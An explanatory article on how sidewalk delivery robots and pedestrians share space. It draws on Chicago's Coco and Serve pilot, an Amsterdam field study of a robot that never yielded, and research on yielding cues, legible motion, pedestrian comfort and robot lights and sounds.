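On Monday 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago came across a cluster of Coco robots on the pavement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that she posted a video captioned "Run route was crowded this morning". The summary of CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) places the robots in the Lincoln Park neighbourhood and mentions residents' frustration about blocked pavements.

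*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) reports Coco's explanation that a "deployment error" made several robots change route simultaneously as they left their station for the day. The company apologised and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards. This is the company's own account, and a short video can't confirm the cause.

None of these reports mentions an injury, so the event would not appear in any count of collisions. A runner can go round a cluster of robots by stepping off the kerb, but someone in a wheelchair may have to wait or turn back. Coco didn't say whether the robots were waiting for one another. If they were, a duty to yield would have prolonged the jam, because one of the robots had to move first to clear it.

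Robots could in principle settle such things by radio. ISO 21423, a standard published in 2026, covers communication between mobile robots from different makers. Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026) describes it as a standard for industrial robots that share one site, such as a warehouse. It doesn't cover pavements, and it would not have addressed the trouble in Chicago, where all the robots in the cluster belonged to the same company. It might be a useful model if rival fleets begin to get in each other's way.

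The best-known complaint from a wheelchair user also concerns obstruction. In 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship's robots after a student said that one had trapped her in a kerb ramp, the short slope between road and pavement. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* says that the robots apparently waited in the ramp for a chance to cross the road. Waiting there is cautious around cars, but it blocks what may be a wheelchair user's only way off the road.

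Blind pedestrians face a related problem, since a robot that stops and silently waits for them to pass is an obstacle they can't see. There is less public information about actual encounters. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco is sending data on obstacles its robots find to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind users. This could help someone avoid a hole in the pavement, but it doesn't show how well the robots themselves keep out of a blind person's way.

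### What Chicago has decided so far

Chicago's delivery robots still operate under a pilot that the City Council approved in 2022. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports that Coco began operating in December 2024 and its competitor Serve Robotics in September 2025. About 100 robots were operating by March 2026, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026).

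Opposition grew along with the fleets. Josh Robertson, a Lincoln Park resident who started a petition to pause the programme, told WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) that the robots had seemed futuristic until his family first had to step aside for one. His experience is probably typical, since people usually give way to robots regardless of the law.

In February 2026 Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward on the council, refused to let either company expand there. *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), published in his 1st Ward Newsletter, reported that 83.7 per cent of the residents who answered a survey strongly opposed expansion. People who dislike the robots were presumably more likely to respond, so the figure may overstate opposition across the ward. La Spata did not ask Coco to leave the small area where it already operated.

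The following month, a Serve robot and a Coco robot shattered the glass of two bus shelters within days of each other. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* quotes La Spata as saying that the case "continues to be made" that the robots struggle to operate safely in the city. But Mayor Brandon Johnson said that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what works and what needs improvement. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council acts.

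### Should some robots go first?

The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, published in September 2025, calls the default that robots always give way "inadequate" for the range of robots now appearing in public. Its examples include a self-driving wheelchair in an airport, a robotic guide dog leading a blind person, and a robot carrying emergency supplies to a cardiac patient.

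Self-driving wheelchairs and robot guide dogs are easier cases because a person is travelling with the robot. Giving way to someone in a self-driving wheelchair is still giving way to a pedestrian, even though that person isn't steering. The difficulty is mostly legal wording. Pennsylvania's definition of a pedestrian covers a disabled person in a powered device "operated by" that person, and a chair that steers itself may not qualify. Legislators could fix this by amending the definition, without giving new rights to machines that carry only parcels.

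Medical deliveries would need an exception to the rule that robots give way, but the article raises the main objections to making one. A delivery company could program its robots to exaggerate their urgency, and a traffic authority would have trouble checking whether a sealed box contains medicine. Customers who pay for a premium service might also get priority over people on foot.

Even if nobody cheated, pedestrians would have to notice that a robot had priority, understand its light or sound signal, and get out of its way, which is hardest for people who see, hear or move with difficulty. The article says that disabled people should not bear extra burdens, yet it suggests a phone app to warn pedestrians with poor sight or hearing that a priority robot is coming, and having to carry and listen to the app would be an extra burden.

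The time saved by giving robots priority would often be small. At 5 mph, a robot takes about seven and a half minutes to cover a kilometre. If it stops for six people and loses five seconds each time, it arrives half a minute late. Half a minute can matter in a cardiac emergency, but a person on a bicycle would save far more time without asking anyone on the pavement to move. The argument for priority is stronger in a hospital, where staff can learn which robots are urgent and somebody can check what they carry. The article proposes early trials on hospital campuses and in airports, and it seems sensible to limit priority to those places until the trials produce evidence.

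A joint study is firmer that robots should do the adapting. MassRobotics, a robotics centre in Boston that helped produce it, summarises the position as "the burden of adaptation must fall on the robot, not on bystanders", because bystanders have had no training and never agreed to take part. ASTM International, which writes technical standards, produced the study with MassRobotics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Urban Robotics Foundation. It grew out of a workshop in Boston in September 2025 with people from government, industry, healthcare and urban planning, and The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) announced it in April.

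The study recommends that authorities register robots, make them easy to identify, and set basic safety requirements that specify results rather than particular technologies. It also recommends operating rules that vary with place, time of day and crowding. Such rules could keep robots out of kerb ramps, which a general duty to yield evidently did not do. The study's core safety requirements also include making a robot's purpose and intentions clear to people who have never seen one, and ensuring that emergency crews can identify a robot quickly and intervene.

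The recommendation most relevant to Tempe is standardised incident reporting, modelled on aviation and backed by limited "black box" data from the robot. This data could show whether the robot detected a car before it reversed, and whether it detected Perez at all. The summary does not specify who would hold the data or how much of it the public would see.

### Injuries without distances, distances without injuries

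Supporters and opponents of the robots both make claims about safety that nobody can check. Calculating a collision rate requires the number of collisions and a measure of exposure, usually distance travelled, but companies tend to publish one without the other. Coco mentioned "more than one million miles of deliveries" when it called its bus shelter crash the first of its kind, but it was talking about collisions with structures, not injuries to people. Serve has said that its robots completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries without a serious incident, according to the Miami Herald, but that statement includes neither a distance nor a definition of "serious".

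Chicago comes closest to having both mileage and incident counts. In 2025, Coco and Serve together logged nearly 30,000 miles on its pavements and reported "just a handful" of safety incidents to the city, according to Government Technology. If a handful means five, that is about one incident for every 6,000 miles. But the incidents reported to the city included a robot recovered from a canal and three that were "flipped", apparently by people, so the rate is a poor measure of danger to pedestrians.

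That year's injury count is uncertain. A 33-year-old man said that he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus injection. Serve said that he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. If he was hurt and nobody else was, one injury in 30,000 miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5,400 miles to one in 1.2 million (the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single event). For a fleet that covers 30,000 miles a year, that range runs from between five and six injuries a year to one in 40 years.

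More miles would narrow that range, but only if companies counted injuries in the same way and reported all of them. At present many events come to light by chance. The Tempe collision became widely known about a year later because 404 Media requested the police report. 404 Media had already found that Starship wanted university police to contact the company first after an incident, so that it could "lead" the investigation. Distance is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because a mile along an empty street at dawn involves fewer conflicts than a hundred metres outside a railway station at rush hour.

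In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report driverless car crashes on public roads, and it has published the reports. The order covers motor vehicles, whereas Pennsylvania law classifies delivery robots as pedestrians.

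## A robot that never gave way: 427 encounters in Amsterdam

Nearly all encounters between people and robots end without contact, so collision reports leave them out. In the summer of 2022, a team at Delft University of Technology recorded several hundred such encounters in Amsterdam, using a robot that did not try to avoid people. The team wanted to know when and how people yield to a robot, which is hard to tell if the robot is yielding too. The study is a chapter of Zhou's doctoral thesis.

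The study took place at the Marineterrein, a former navy base near the city centre that now has offices, cafés, an outdoor gym and a place to swim. Few cars enter it. Some passages are only about 1.5 metres wide, but there are also broad streets and open ground.

### How the team ran the encounters

The robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Husky, weighed 50 kilograms and was 67 centimetres wide and 39 centimetres tall. An operator drove it by remote control along one side of the path at 1.0 metre per second, a slow walking pace. The operator steered round parked bicycles and cars but did not steer away from people or towards them. The robot made an emergency stop only if someone came within 50 centimetres of its front, then continued along the same line once the way was clear.

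The operator had to stay within about ten metres of the robot, so they posed as a passer-by, for example by walking on the other side of the street or looking elsewhere. Nobody told the pedestrians about the experiment beforehand, though signs at the entrances identified the area as a site for field research. A second observer noted each conflict on a paper form, because filming would have invaded people's privacy. In well over 30 hours they recorded 427 conflicts, about one every four minutes.

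The emergency stop gave people little protection. In the earlier example, a factory arm moving at the same speed had to begin stopping when a person was still 1.09 metres away. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot approaching at 1.0 metres per second closes a 50-centimetre gap in about a fifth of a second, before an operator can react. The stop could help someone who was standing still or nearly so, but everyone else had to avoid the robot themselves.

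### How people yielded

The robot had to make an emergency stop in 13 conflicts (3 per cent). In the other 414, people got out of its way, and Zhou reports no collisions. How they yielded depended on the direction they came from. Many changed both path and speed, so the last two columns of the table overlap.

| Type of conflict | Share of all conflicts | Changed path | Changed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
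| Head-on | 69% | 249 of 277 (90%) | 68 of 277 (25%) |
| From behind (the person overtakes the robot) | 17% | 56 of 66 (85%) | 34 of 66 (52%) |
| Crossing | 14% | 36 of 51 (71%) | 41 of 51 (80%) |

The geometry probably explains most of this. Slowing down only postpones a head-on collision, but someone whose path crosses the robot's can avoid a collision by arriving a second later.

The observers also rated how early people yielded, from 1 (very early, sometimes more than 15 metres away) to 7 (the last moment). Most yielded fairly early. People who yielded later tended to pass closer to the robot. Those who passed close enough to touch it had an average score of 4.29, while those who kept several metres away averaged 1.58. One sentence in the thesis states the opposite, which must be a slip given the averages reported with it.

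The width of the passage made little difference overall, with average scores of 3.22 in narrow places and 3.55 in broad ones, but its effect varied with age. Older people yielded later than younger people on narrow pavements but earlier on wide ones. Zhou suggests that some older people had trouble moving and expected the robot to make room where space was tight. People on their own yielded earlier than pairs, and pairs earlier than larger groups.

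People standing still were much less likely to move out of the way. They were involved in only 14 conflicts, but five of these ended in an emergency stop, compared with eight of the other 413. Some may not have noticed the robot, and others may have thought that whoever is moving should go round. Nine people blocked the robot on purpose to see what it would do. Three made it stop, but most of the others gave up at the last moment, apparently because it did not react.

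The operators were instructed not to give way, but on three occasions, when the robot met someone carrying large boxes, the operator realised afterwards that they had done so. There were only seven people with pushchairs, but they passed closer to the robot than others did and watched it for longer, which the observers took as a sign that they expected it to yield.

### What the pedestrians thought

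The team interviewed 60 people right after 32 of the encounters. Most were positive and called the robot "strange", "interesting" or "nice", and people mentioned initial discomfort in only five interviews. They were more critical when asked whether the robot should change its behaviour. In 11 interviews at least one person clearly thought it should, in seven nobody did, and the other 14 were in between. People who met the robot on a narrow street were much more likely to want it to adapt.

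People who were dissatisfied with the robot yielded almost as promptly as those who were not. Three quarters of those who felt strongly that it should adapt moved early or very early, compared with four in five of those who were content with it as it was. The dissatisfied people tended to give the robot less space and look at it for longer, and a robot might one day use such cues. But a company that knows only that people moved out of the way cannot infer that they were happy to do so.

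### What a low collision count can hide

The Amsterdam robot did nothing to avoid pedestrians except stop at the last moment, yet none of its 427 conflicts led to a reported collision. A company running such a robot could truthfully advertise that record, even in a state whose law requires robots to yield. But a low collision count can't show that a robot gives way, because the count will also be low if people do all the avoiding. When the robot simulated by Probst and colleagues ignored everyone, the simulated pedestrians did almost all the avoiding, and the people in Amsterdam behaved much the same way.

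Observations at one site can establish that people sometimes yield to a robot that never gives way, but not how often people elsewhere would. There were hardly any cars here, so stepping into the road was easy, and many visitors had time to spare. The robot was also a novelty, and a few interviewees asked whether it was for bomb disposal, a suspicion that would give people reason to keep clear. Some people may have noticed the operator and assumed that somebody was in control.

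The paper forms add some uncertainty. When both observers recorded the same 20 conflicts, they agreed every time on whether people had yielded, but only 14 times on whether people had changed speed. The thesis's breakdown of conflict types by width adds up to 501 conflicts instead of 427, and its text and summary table differ on whether people at crossings yielded late or early. Zhou ran no significance tests because the tests would have used the same data the team had already searched for patterns. The finding that people nearly always yielded is solid for this site, but the differences by age and group size are better treated as suggestions for further research.

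The study provides the least evidence about people who cannot easily step aside, because the observers saw few vulnerable pedestrians. In the narrowest passages the robot left at most 83 centimetres free, so someone with a walking frame might have had to turn back. A collision count would not include that person, or the student in Pittsburgh who said a robot had trapped her on a kerb ramp. A count of conflicts would also leave out anyone who stays at home because of the robots.

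Researchers can learn more by counting conflicts as well as collisions. One project listed by METRANS, a transport research consortium in California, planned to film delivery robots at five busy locations and use a "surrogate safety measure", which estimates danger from conflicts and can reveal a dangerous junction long before anyone is hurt. But unless researchers also record who moved, a robot that yields early and one that relies on pedestrians to yield would appear equally safe.

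### Robots that do try to avoid people

The Amsterdam robot was an extreme case, since commercial robots usually stop for people or go round them, but people do much of the avoiding even with those robots. In August 2023, researchers filmed 498 people walking through an underground passage in Ulm, Germany, past one of two cleaning robots designed to avoid obstacles. Of these, 55 per cent changed course, nearly all of them while more than 1.2 metres away. The figure was 64 per cent for the larger robot and 48 per cent for the smaller one. The overall 55 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 97 per cent in Amsterdam, because the Ulm study counted people who were never on a collision course. Two researchers who coded the same footage also had trouble agreeing on who had changed course.

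Only 38 of the people in Ulm were looking at a phone, and they changed course about as often as everyone else. That is reassuring, but the robots there were large and noisy, and delivery robots can be harder to notice. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes office workers in a business district hurrying along while looking down at their phones, and their encounters with knee-high robots led to abrupt stops and near-collisions. In a slower, more residential district, people were more likely to show curiosity or sympathy towards the robots. The same robot may seem well behaved in one part of a city and a nuisance in another.

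In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 encounters between people and Serve Robotics' delivery robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven people veered, five stopped or slowed down, and nine made no noticeable change. People veered further on narrow or crowded pavements, sometimes into the street. With so few encounters, the proportions could easily be very different in a larger sample, but the study does show people making way for a commercial robot in ordinary use.

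Strigina, Schrödel and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian*, drove a robot along a fixed urban route for four weeks and found that narrow paths and dense crowds made conflicts more likely. Slowing the robot down does not solve the problem by itself, because a slow robot caused congestion, although a fast one put people under more stress.

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two kinds of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. The robots could get around without bumping into people, but people often had to move to make this possible. One robot headed for a gap between the first and second person in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled from side to side, then turned and went round the queue, so a third person had to step out of its way. Another was cleaning in front of a gate when a plane began to unload, and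 it got stuck among the passengers until a supervisor drove it away. Brown and colleagues chose clips that brought out such difficulties, so the clips can't show how common these are, but they do show kinds of effort that a collision count leaves out.

### Moving aside and stopping

The interviews in Amsterdam suggested that people want a robot to adapt in narrow places, but did not show how it should adapt. *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors* (Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which 12 people walked along marked paths between 0.8 and 1.2 metres wide. An operator made a small robot do things such as block their way, speed up suddenly or follow them. The participants pressed a button whenever they thought the robot was behaving inappropriately. Of their 139 complaints, 59 were about blocking and 48 were about acceleration.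 Only five were about the robot being too close, perhaps because people expect to pass close to things on a narrow path.

A week later, the participants watched recordings of these moments and rated 12 possible responses from −2 (strongly inappropriate) to +2 (strongly appropriate).

| What the robot might do next | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Move to the side and stop | 1.19 |
| Move to the side | 1.01 |
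| Back off and stop | 0.54 |
| Stop where it is | 0.06 |
| Slow down | −0.03 |
| Stop abruptly | −0.16 |
| Carry on | −1.43 |

The low rating for simply stopping matters because stopping is the easiest way for a robot to yield. The robot in this experiment was 43 centimetres wide. If it stops in the middle of a path 1.2 metres wide, it leaves less than 40 centimetres on either side, which is too little for most people to walk through comfortably. If it pulls over to the edge first, it leaves 77 centimetres on one side. A much wider robot may not free enough space this way, and would have to wait before entering the narrow stretch.

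Moving aside and stopping was not the top choice for every kind of complaint, and for blocking it scored only slightly higher than moving away (1.17 against 1.10). Preferences also depended on how the researchers asked. Before seeing the list of options, 11 participants agreed that a single response could work in most situations, and eight of those 11 chose stopping. They favoured moving aside only when they compared the options. They also had to imagine the responses they were rating, and all 12 had experience in design, so older or disabled people might well choose differently.

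Zhou and colleagues conclude more broadly that people want the robot to adapt while they carry on as before. When asked how they would have liked each encounter to continue, participants always described what the robot should do and never mentioned changing their own behaviour. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 3 in 10⁴², but it treats the 139 answers as independent when only 12 people gave them. If each person counts once, the probability is about 1 in 2,000. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but participants may have answered this way because they had been told to look for mistakes by the robot, which made it natural to suggest how the robot should correct those mistakes.

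The participants were also poor judges of whether the robot was responding to them. In 96 of the 139 cases they thought that it had changed its behaviour after they pressed the button, though the operator did not know they had pressed it. A similar misunderstanding can occur when a robot stops. At the airport, Brown and colleagues filmed a robot that halted in front of a mother and child. It had not stopped to let them go first, but they could not have known that from the way it stopped. They waited a few seconds and then started to walk round it. The robot set off again into their new path, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past in time.

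## Showing a person at a doorway that the robot will wait

A doorway is harder to share than a corridor because the robot and the person can't go through at the same time. A robot that will let the person go first has to make this clear, or both may stand and wait. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (Hetherington, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared five movements a robot could use to signal that a person can go ahead.

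In the scenario, a person and a robot approached each other head-on, both heading for the same doorway at the side. The robot was 1.73 metres tall, with a sensor tower on a wheeled base 63 centimetres wide. It drove up at 0.7 metres per second and then made one of the five movements.

| Cue | What the robot did | Viewers who understood that they should go first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stopped abruptly at the edge of the doorway | 75% |
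| Decelerate | Slowed down over the last metre, then stopped | Between 75% and 85% |
| Retreat | Stopped abruptly, then backed up 10 centimetres | 85% |
| Tilt | Stopped abruptly, then turned 40 degrees away from the doorway | Between 75% and 85% |
| Nudge | Stopped abruptly, then turned towards the doorway and back twice | 75% |

The 102 participants watched silent videos online rather than meeting the robot. The videos were filmed from the pedestrian's side and zoomed to imitate walking. After each one, participants said who should enter first. They also rated how easy the cue was to understand on a seven-point scale. Retreat scored 0.8 points higher than Stop and 0.7 higher than Decelerate, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The percentages in the table are weaker evidence, since ten percentage points amount to about ten people.

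The researchers had expected Nudge to do best because it resembles a person waving someone through. A quarter of the viewers misread it, yet viewers were more confident in their reading of Nudge than of any other cue except Retreat. This is a problem because someone who confidently misreads the cue has no reason to hesitate.

A more serious limitation is that the robot yielded in all five videos. A viewer who assumed that robots always give way would have got every answer right without looking at the cue. The study therefore shows how often people recognise that a robot is waiting, but not how often they would think a robot was waiting when it was about to move. That mistake is more dangerous because it can put someone in the robot's path, whereas failing to recognise a waiting robot only delays them by a few seconds.

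Backing up also needs free space behind the robot. The woman in Tempe was walking behind a delivery robot when it reversed into her, and Hetherington and colleagues ask how pedestrians behind the robot would react. Backing up doesn't help if the robot still blocks the way afterwards. Hetherington and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which the robot moved aside for this reason. Zhou's participants also preferred the robot to move aside on narrow paths.

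### Why a stopped robot is ambiguous

A person who stops at a door to let someone else through usually signals this with a glance, a step back or a wave of the hand. If a robot merely stops, people may not know whether it is waiting for them, has broken down, has reached its destination or is about to set off again.

Maria Maasikamäe had tested delivery robots for Starship for almost seven years when she wrote her master's thesis, *How to Share Sidewalks With Autonomous Robots?* (Maasikamäe, 2024). She describes how passers-by react to a robot standing still on a snowy pavement. They stop, watch from a distance and then come closer, and some try to help because nothing about the robot shows whether it needs help. She also showed 12 people videos of a robot on a Tallinn street, pausing each video just before the robot turned, started or stopped. None of them could tell what the robot would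 do next when it had only its usual small lights.

Backing away from a door is a clearer sign that a robot will wait than stopping is. A robot might stop for many reasons, but it would have little reason to back away if it planned to go through.

### The mathematics of predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) expressed this kind of reasoning mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Every path has a score, such as its length, and the predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest score.

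An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards from the motion. If all goals G seemed equally likely at the start, the formula is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[cost so far + best cost from here to G] + best cost from the start to G)

The exponent measures how much of a detour the robot has made if G is its goal. The bigger the detour, the less probable G becomes. Legible motion is the path that keeps the true goal as probable as possible, with the early part of the path counting most.

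Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and may be heading for a goal on the left at (−1, 4) or one on the right at (1, 4). Distances are in metres, and paths are scored by length, with shorter ones better. The goals are equally far from the start, and the distance covered so far is the same for both, so only the remaining distances matter. The table compares two paths to the right-hand goal when the robot has moved one metre forward, to y = 1.

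| | Straight path | Path that swings out |
|---|---|---|
| Position at height 1 | (0.25, 1) | (0.75, 1) |
| Distance left to the right-hand goal | 3.09 m | 3.01 m |
| Distance left to the left-hand goal | 3.25 m | 3.47 m |
| Probability of the right-hand goal | 1 / (1 + e^−0.16) = 0.54 | 1 / (1 + e^−0.46) = 0.61 |
| Length of the whole path | 4.12 m | 4.26 m |

The straight path doesn't reach a probability of 0.61 until height 2, halfway to the goal. An observer can therefore be as sure of the robot's goal after one metre of the path that swings out as after two metres of the straight one. Swinging out makes the path 14 centimetres longer, and it looks odd to anyone who already knows where the robot is going.

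A probability of 0.61 is still far from certainty, but it depends on how closely the observer is watching. Goyal and colleagues use a similar formula but divide the costs by λ, a number that represents inattention. The example above has λ = 1. For a very attentive observer with λ = 0.1, the probabilities rise to 0.83 for the straight path and 0.99 for the path with the swing. With λ = 10 they are 0.50 and 0.51, so the swing is almost useless. In practice inattention may matter less than this suggests, since the distracted walkers in their corridor still settled encounters earlier when the robot signalled a side.

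Taken literally, the formula always favours a wider swing. A robot that went out to x = 3 at height 1 would raise the probability to 0.80, though its path would be 64 per cent longer. An observer would probably conclude that it was going somewhere else, a possibility the formula leaves out because it includes only two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could depart from what people expect. Novice observers found exaggerated motion easier to read within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the robot's goal.

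The theory also helps explain why signalling the destination had so little effect in the corridor. The two possible destinations were at opposite ends, so the most efficient path towards one was already the clearest sign that the robot was not going to the other, and exaggerating that path would have added nothing.

A robot at a doorway may be going in or waiting. Stopping at the edge fits both goals, but backing up is a detour for a robot that is going in. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, backing up 10 centimetres would raise the probability of waiting only from 0.50 to 0.55 in a model that penalises paths by their length in metres. Viewers presumably reacted more to the change of direction than to the distance.

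### Does legible motion make joint work easier?

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible, predictable and functional motion. The functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist about on the way.

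In the third order, the possible cups stood close together. People identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. In the first order, the cups stood far apart and there was no difference, because a direct reach already made the goal obvious.

The gain did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen people finished the third order sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the videos, some people guessed the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Legible motion also follows a curved path, which would take longer at a fixed speed, but the experiment did not measure this disadvantage because the researchers made every reach last equally long.

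Functional motion did much worse than either of the others, but the researchers had generated several functional paths for each reach and deliberately used the least legible one. Participants thought that the robot was searching, playing or trying to trick them. This matters for designers of yielding robots because people may read intentions into movements that have none.

The participants also tended to misjudge what they would have expected, rating the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, apparently because it had made their work easier. When 16 other people watched videos without having to guess the goal, they chose the predictable motion as the one they expected about 70 per cent of the time. The oddness of a legible path may therefore bother onlookers more than the people who rely on the path.

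Passing a robot in a corridor differs from watching one reach for a cup because the observer is moving too. Goyal and colleagues measured how abruptly people changed speed as they walked, and found that they moved more smoothly past a robot that signalled its passing side than past one that signalled its destination or nothing. One participant complained that the robot that signalled its destination "took the same path I was moving". But when people were asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, their answers did not differ significantly between the five controllers. This may have been the wrong question, since people needed to know only which side the robot would take.

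Among the 45 distracted walkers, one of the two side-signalling controllers still made walking significantly smoother than the controller that gave no signal. The difference seemed larger for people who walked faster, although the overall test for an effect of speed was inconclusive. There is thus fairly good evidence that legible motion helps people coordinate sooner, but weaker evidence that it saves time overall.

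### How comfortable people feel as a robot passes

Someone may understand what a robot is about to do and still dislike how fast or how close it comes. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers at a university in Taiwan walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. The robot approached half the volunteers five times each at 1.4 metres per second, and the other half five times each at 2.8. The slower speed is a normal walking pace, and the faster one is a little above the top speed of Coco's delivery robots. The volunteers thought the robot was driving itself, but an operator was steering it round them by remote control. They rated their comfort from 1 to 5 after each of the 158 usable passes.

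The average comfort rating was 4.04 at the slower speed and 3.56 at the faster one. Comfort also rose with the smallest distance between person and robot, steeply around half a metre and then levelling off. It was most closely related to the shortest projected time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot three metres away, this time is 1.0 second when the robot drives at 1.4 metres per second and 0.68 seconds when it drives at 2.8. The same gap can therefore feel very different, and a rule that sets only a minimum distance would not account for this.

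All of these relationships were modest: on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation was 0.27 for time to collision, 0.22 for distance and 0.21 for speed. The analysis also appears to treat the 158 passes as independent, although only 32 people took part. This matters most for speed, because each person experienced only one speed. The volunteers were aged 23 to 41, and most already knew mobile robots and on average trusted them, so older or more wary people might have reacted more strongly.

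Jafari and colleagues also built a predictor that a robot could use to choose comfortable paths. It combines six measurements, including speed, distance and time to collision. The predictor separated better passes from worse ones to some extent. People gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 64 of the 82 passes it labelled comfortable (78 per cent), compared with 49 per cent of the remaining passes. But most people were comfortable anyway, so the predictor was right for 96 of the 145 passes with complete data, while assuming that everyone was comfortable would have been right for 95. The researchers also tested it on the data they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new people.

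A companion paper, *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), compares the remote-controlled passes with two automatic controllers, apparently with the same volunteers. Both controllers steer as if people and walls pushed the robot away while its destination pulled it forward. The push from people depends on distance in the first controller and on projected time to collision in the second. The second was slower but more comfortable, with a median rating of 4 against 3. Its closest approach to people averaged 0.99 metres, compared with 0.73 metres for the first.

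Even so, people rated the remote-controlled robot at 1.4 metres per second slightly higher than the better automatic controller, though the difference was only just at the usual threshold for significance. The automatic controller did better on the measurements, keeping about the same distance and leaving more time before a collision (0.94 seconds against 0.71). People rated the remote-controlled robot higher for smooth movement, with a median of 5 against 4.

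Jafari and colleagues conclude that smoothness matters for comfort alongside time and distance, though they could not say which features of the motion people perceived as smooth. People who liked an encounter may also have rated everything about it more highly, including its smoothness. If the finding holds, backing up is harder to use as a cue. In an outdoor trial among several pedestrians, the robot using the controller based on time to collision stopped, moved back slightly and adjusted its course before going on. A single short retreat can show a person at a doorway that the robot is waiting, but repeated small reversals on a busy pavement may look like indecision.

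### Lights, sounds and displays

When a robot is standing still, people can't tell from its movement that it is about to set off, but a light can come on before the wheels turn. Maasikamäe fitted a Starship robot with a loudspeaker and a light panel on its lid, filmed it, and showed the videos to the same 12 people who had been unable to predict what the ordinary robot would do.

| Signal | Correct predictions out of 12 |
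|---|---|
| Flashing light on one edge of the lid before a turn | 5 |
| The same light with a ticking sound | 9 |
| Arrow on the lid before a turn | 12 |
| Red light before a gradual stop | 10 |
| Flashing red light at an emergency stop | 6 |
| The same light with a warning sound | 10 |
| Whole lid lit before setting off | 7 |
| Whole lid lit and wheels moving up and down before setting off | 6 |

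Everyone saw the videos in the same order, and some people began to look for signals only after three or four videos, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. Also, most participants were friends or colleagues of the researcher, or people whom those friends and colleagues had recommended. The arrow still did very well. People understood it at once, though many said they preferred the flashing light because it looked more like a car's.

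Maasikamäe then took the robot to a busy pavement by Tallinn's main railway station, where her helpers operated it covertly. Most people glanced at the turn signal and walked on. When the robot made an emergency stop in front of them with flashing lights and beeps, they slowed down and went round it, some visibly annoyed. A young man typing on his phone didn't notice the lid light up and nearly walked into the robot as it pulled out. Raising and lowering the wheels attracted more attention, but in the interviews some people had taken this for a fault, and one found it frightening.

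Signalling gets harder as people get used to the robots. Starship's robots have been in Tallinn since 2015, and one interviewee who had been very interested in them when he moved there said he no longer paid attention to them. Familiarity helps people learn what a signal means, as it did with the turn light that Hart and colleagues tested, but it also makes them less likely to look at the robot. A louder or brighter signal might win back their attention for a while, but it would irritate people who live along the route. One of Maasikamäe's interviewees wanted no sounds at all, and others worried about noise at night.

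Lights and silent movements are also useless to many blind pedestrians, who can't tell a robot that backs up 10 centimetres from one that has stopped. A sound can help, but only if they can tell where it comes from and what it means. One interviewee thought the ticking resembled the sound of a pedestrian crossing, and a blind person who mistook it for one might think it was safe to cross the road. Maasikamäe's interviews can't establish how blind people would interpret these sounds, because all the participants judged the signals from videos.

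Deaf pedestrians have the opposite difficulty. They can see a robot back away from a door or show an arrow, but they will miss a beep from behind, as will anyone listening to music through headphones. A robot that comes up behind someone therefore can't rely on the person noticing any signal and has to be ready to wait or go round. At a doorway, combining movement, light and sound would reach more people than any one of them alone, as long as all three conveyed the same message.

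Robot makers have no common signal for "after you" that they could adopt. Cars offer some conventions, which is probably why most interviewees understood the red light, but drivers have no standard light for giving way either. Some flash their headlights to let others go first, and others to warn that they are coming through. Maasikamäe's interviewees variously took the flashing light on the lid for a turn signal, a reflection, and a sign that the robot was downloading an update. If each company chooses its own lights and sounds, someone who has learned one fleet's signals may misread another's.

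A shared standard could solve that problem, but it would have to govern the robot's behaviour as well as its lights. A robot that shows it is waiting must keep waiting until the person is clear, or the signal makes the encounter more dangerous than it would be without one. People would also need to know whom the signal is for. Hetherington and colleagues found no yielding cue designed for several pedestrians at once. A robot that invites one person through a door may also be inviting someone coming the other way.

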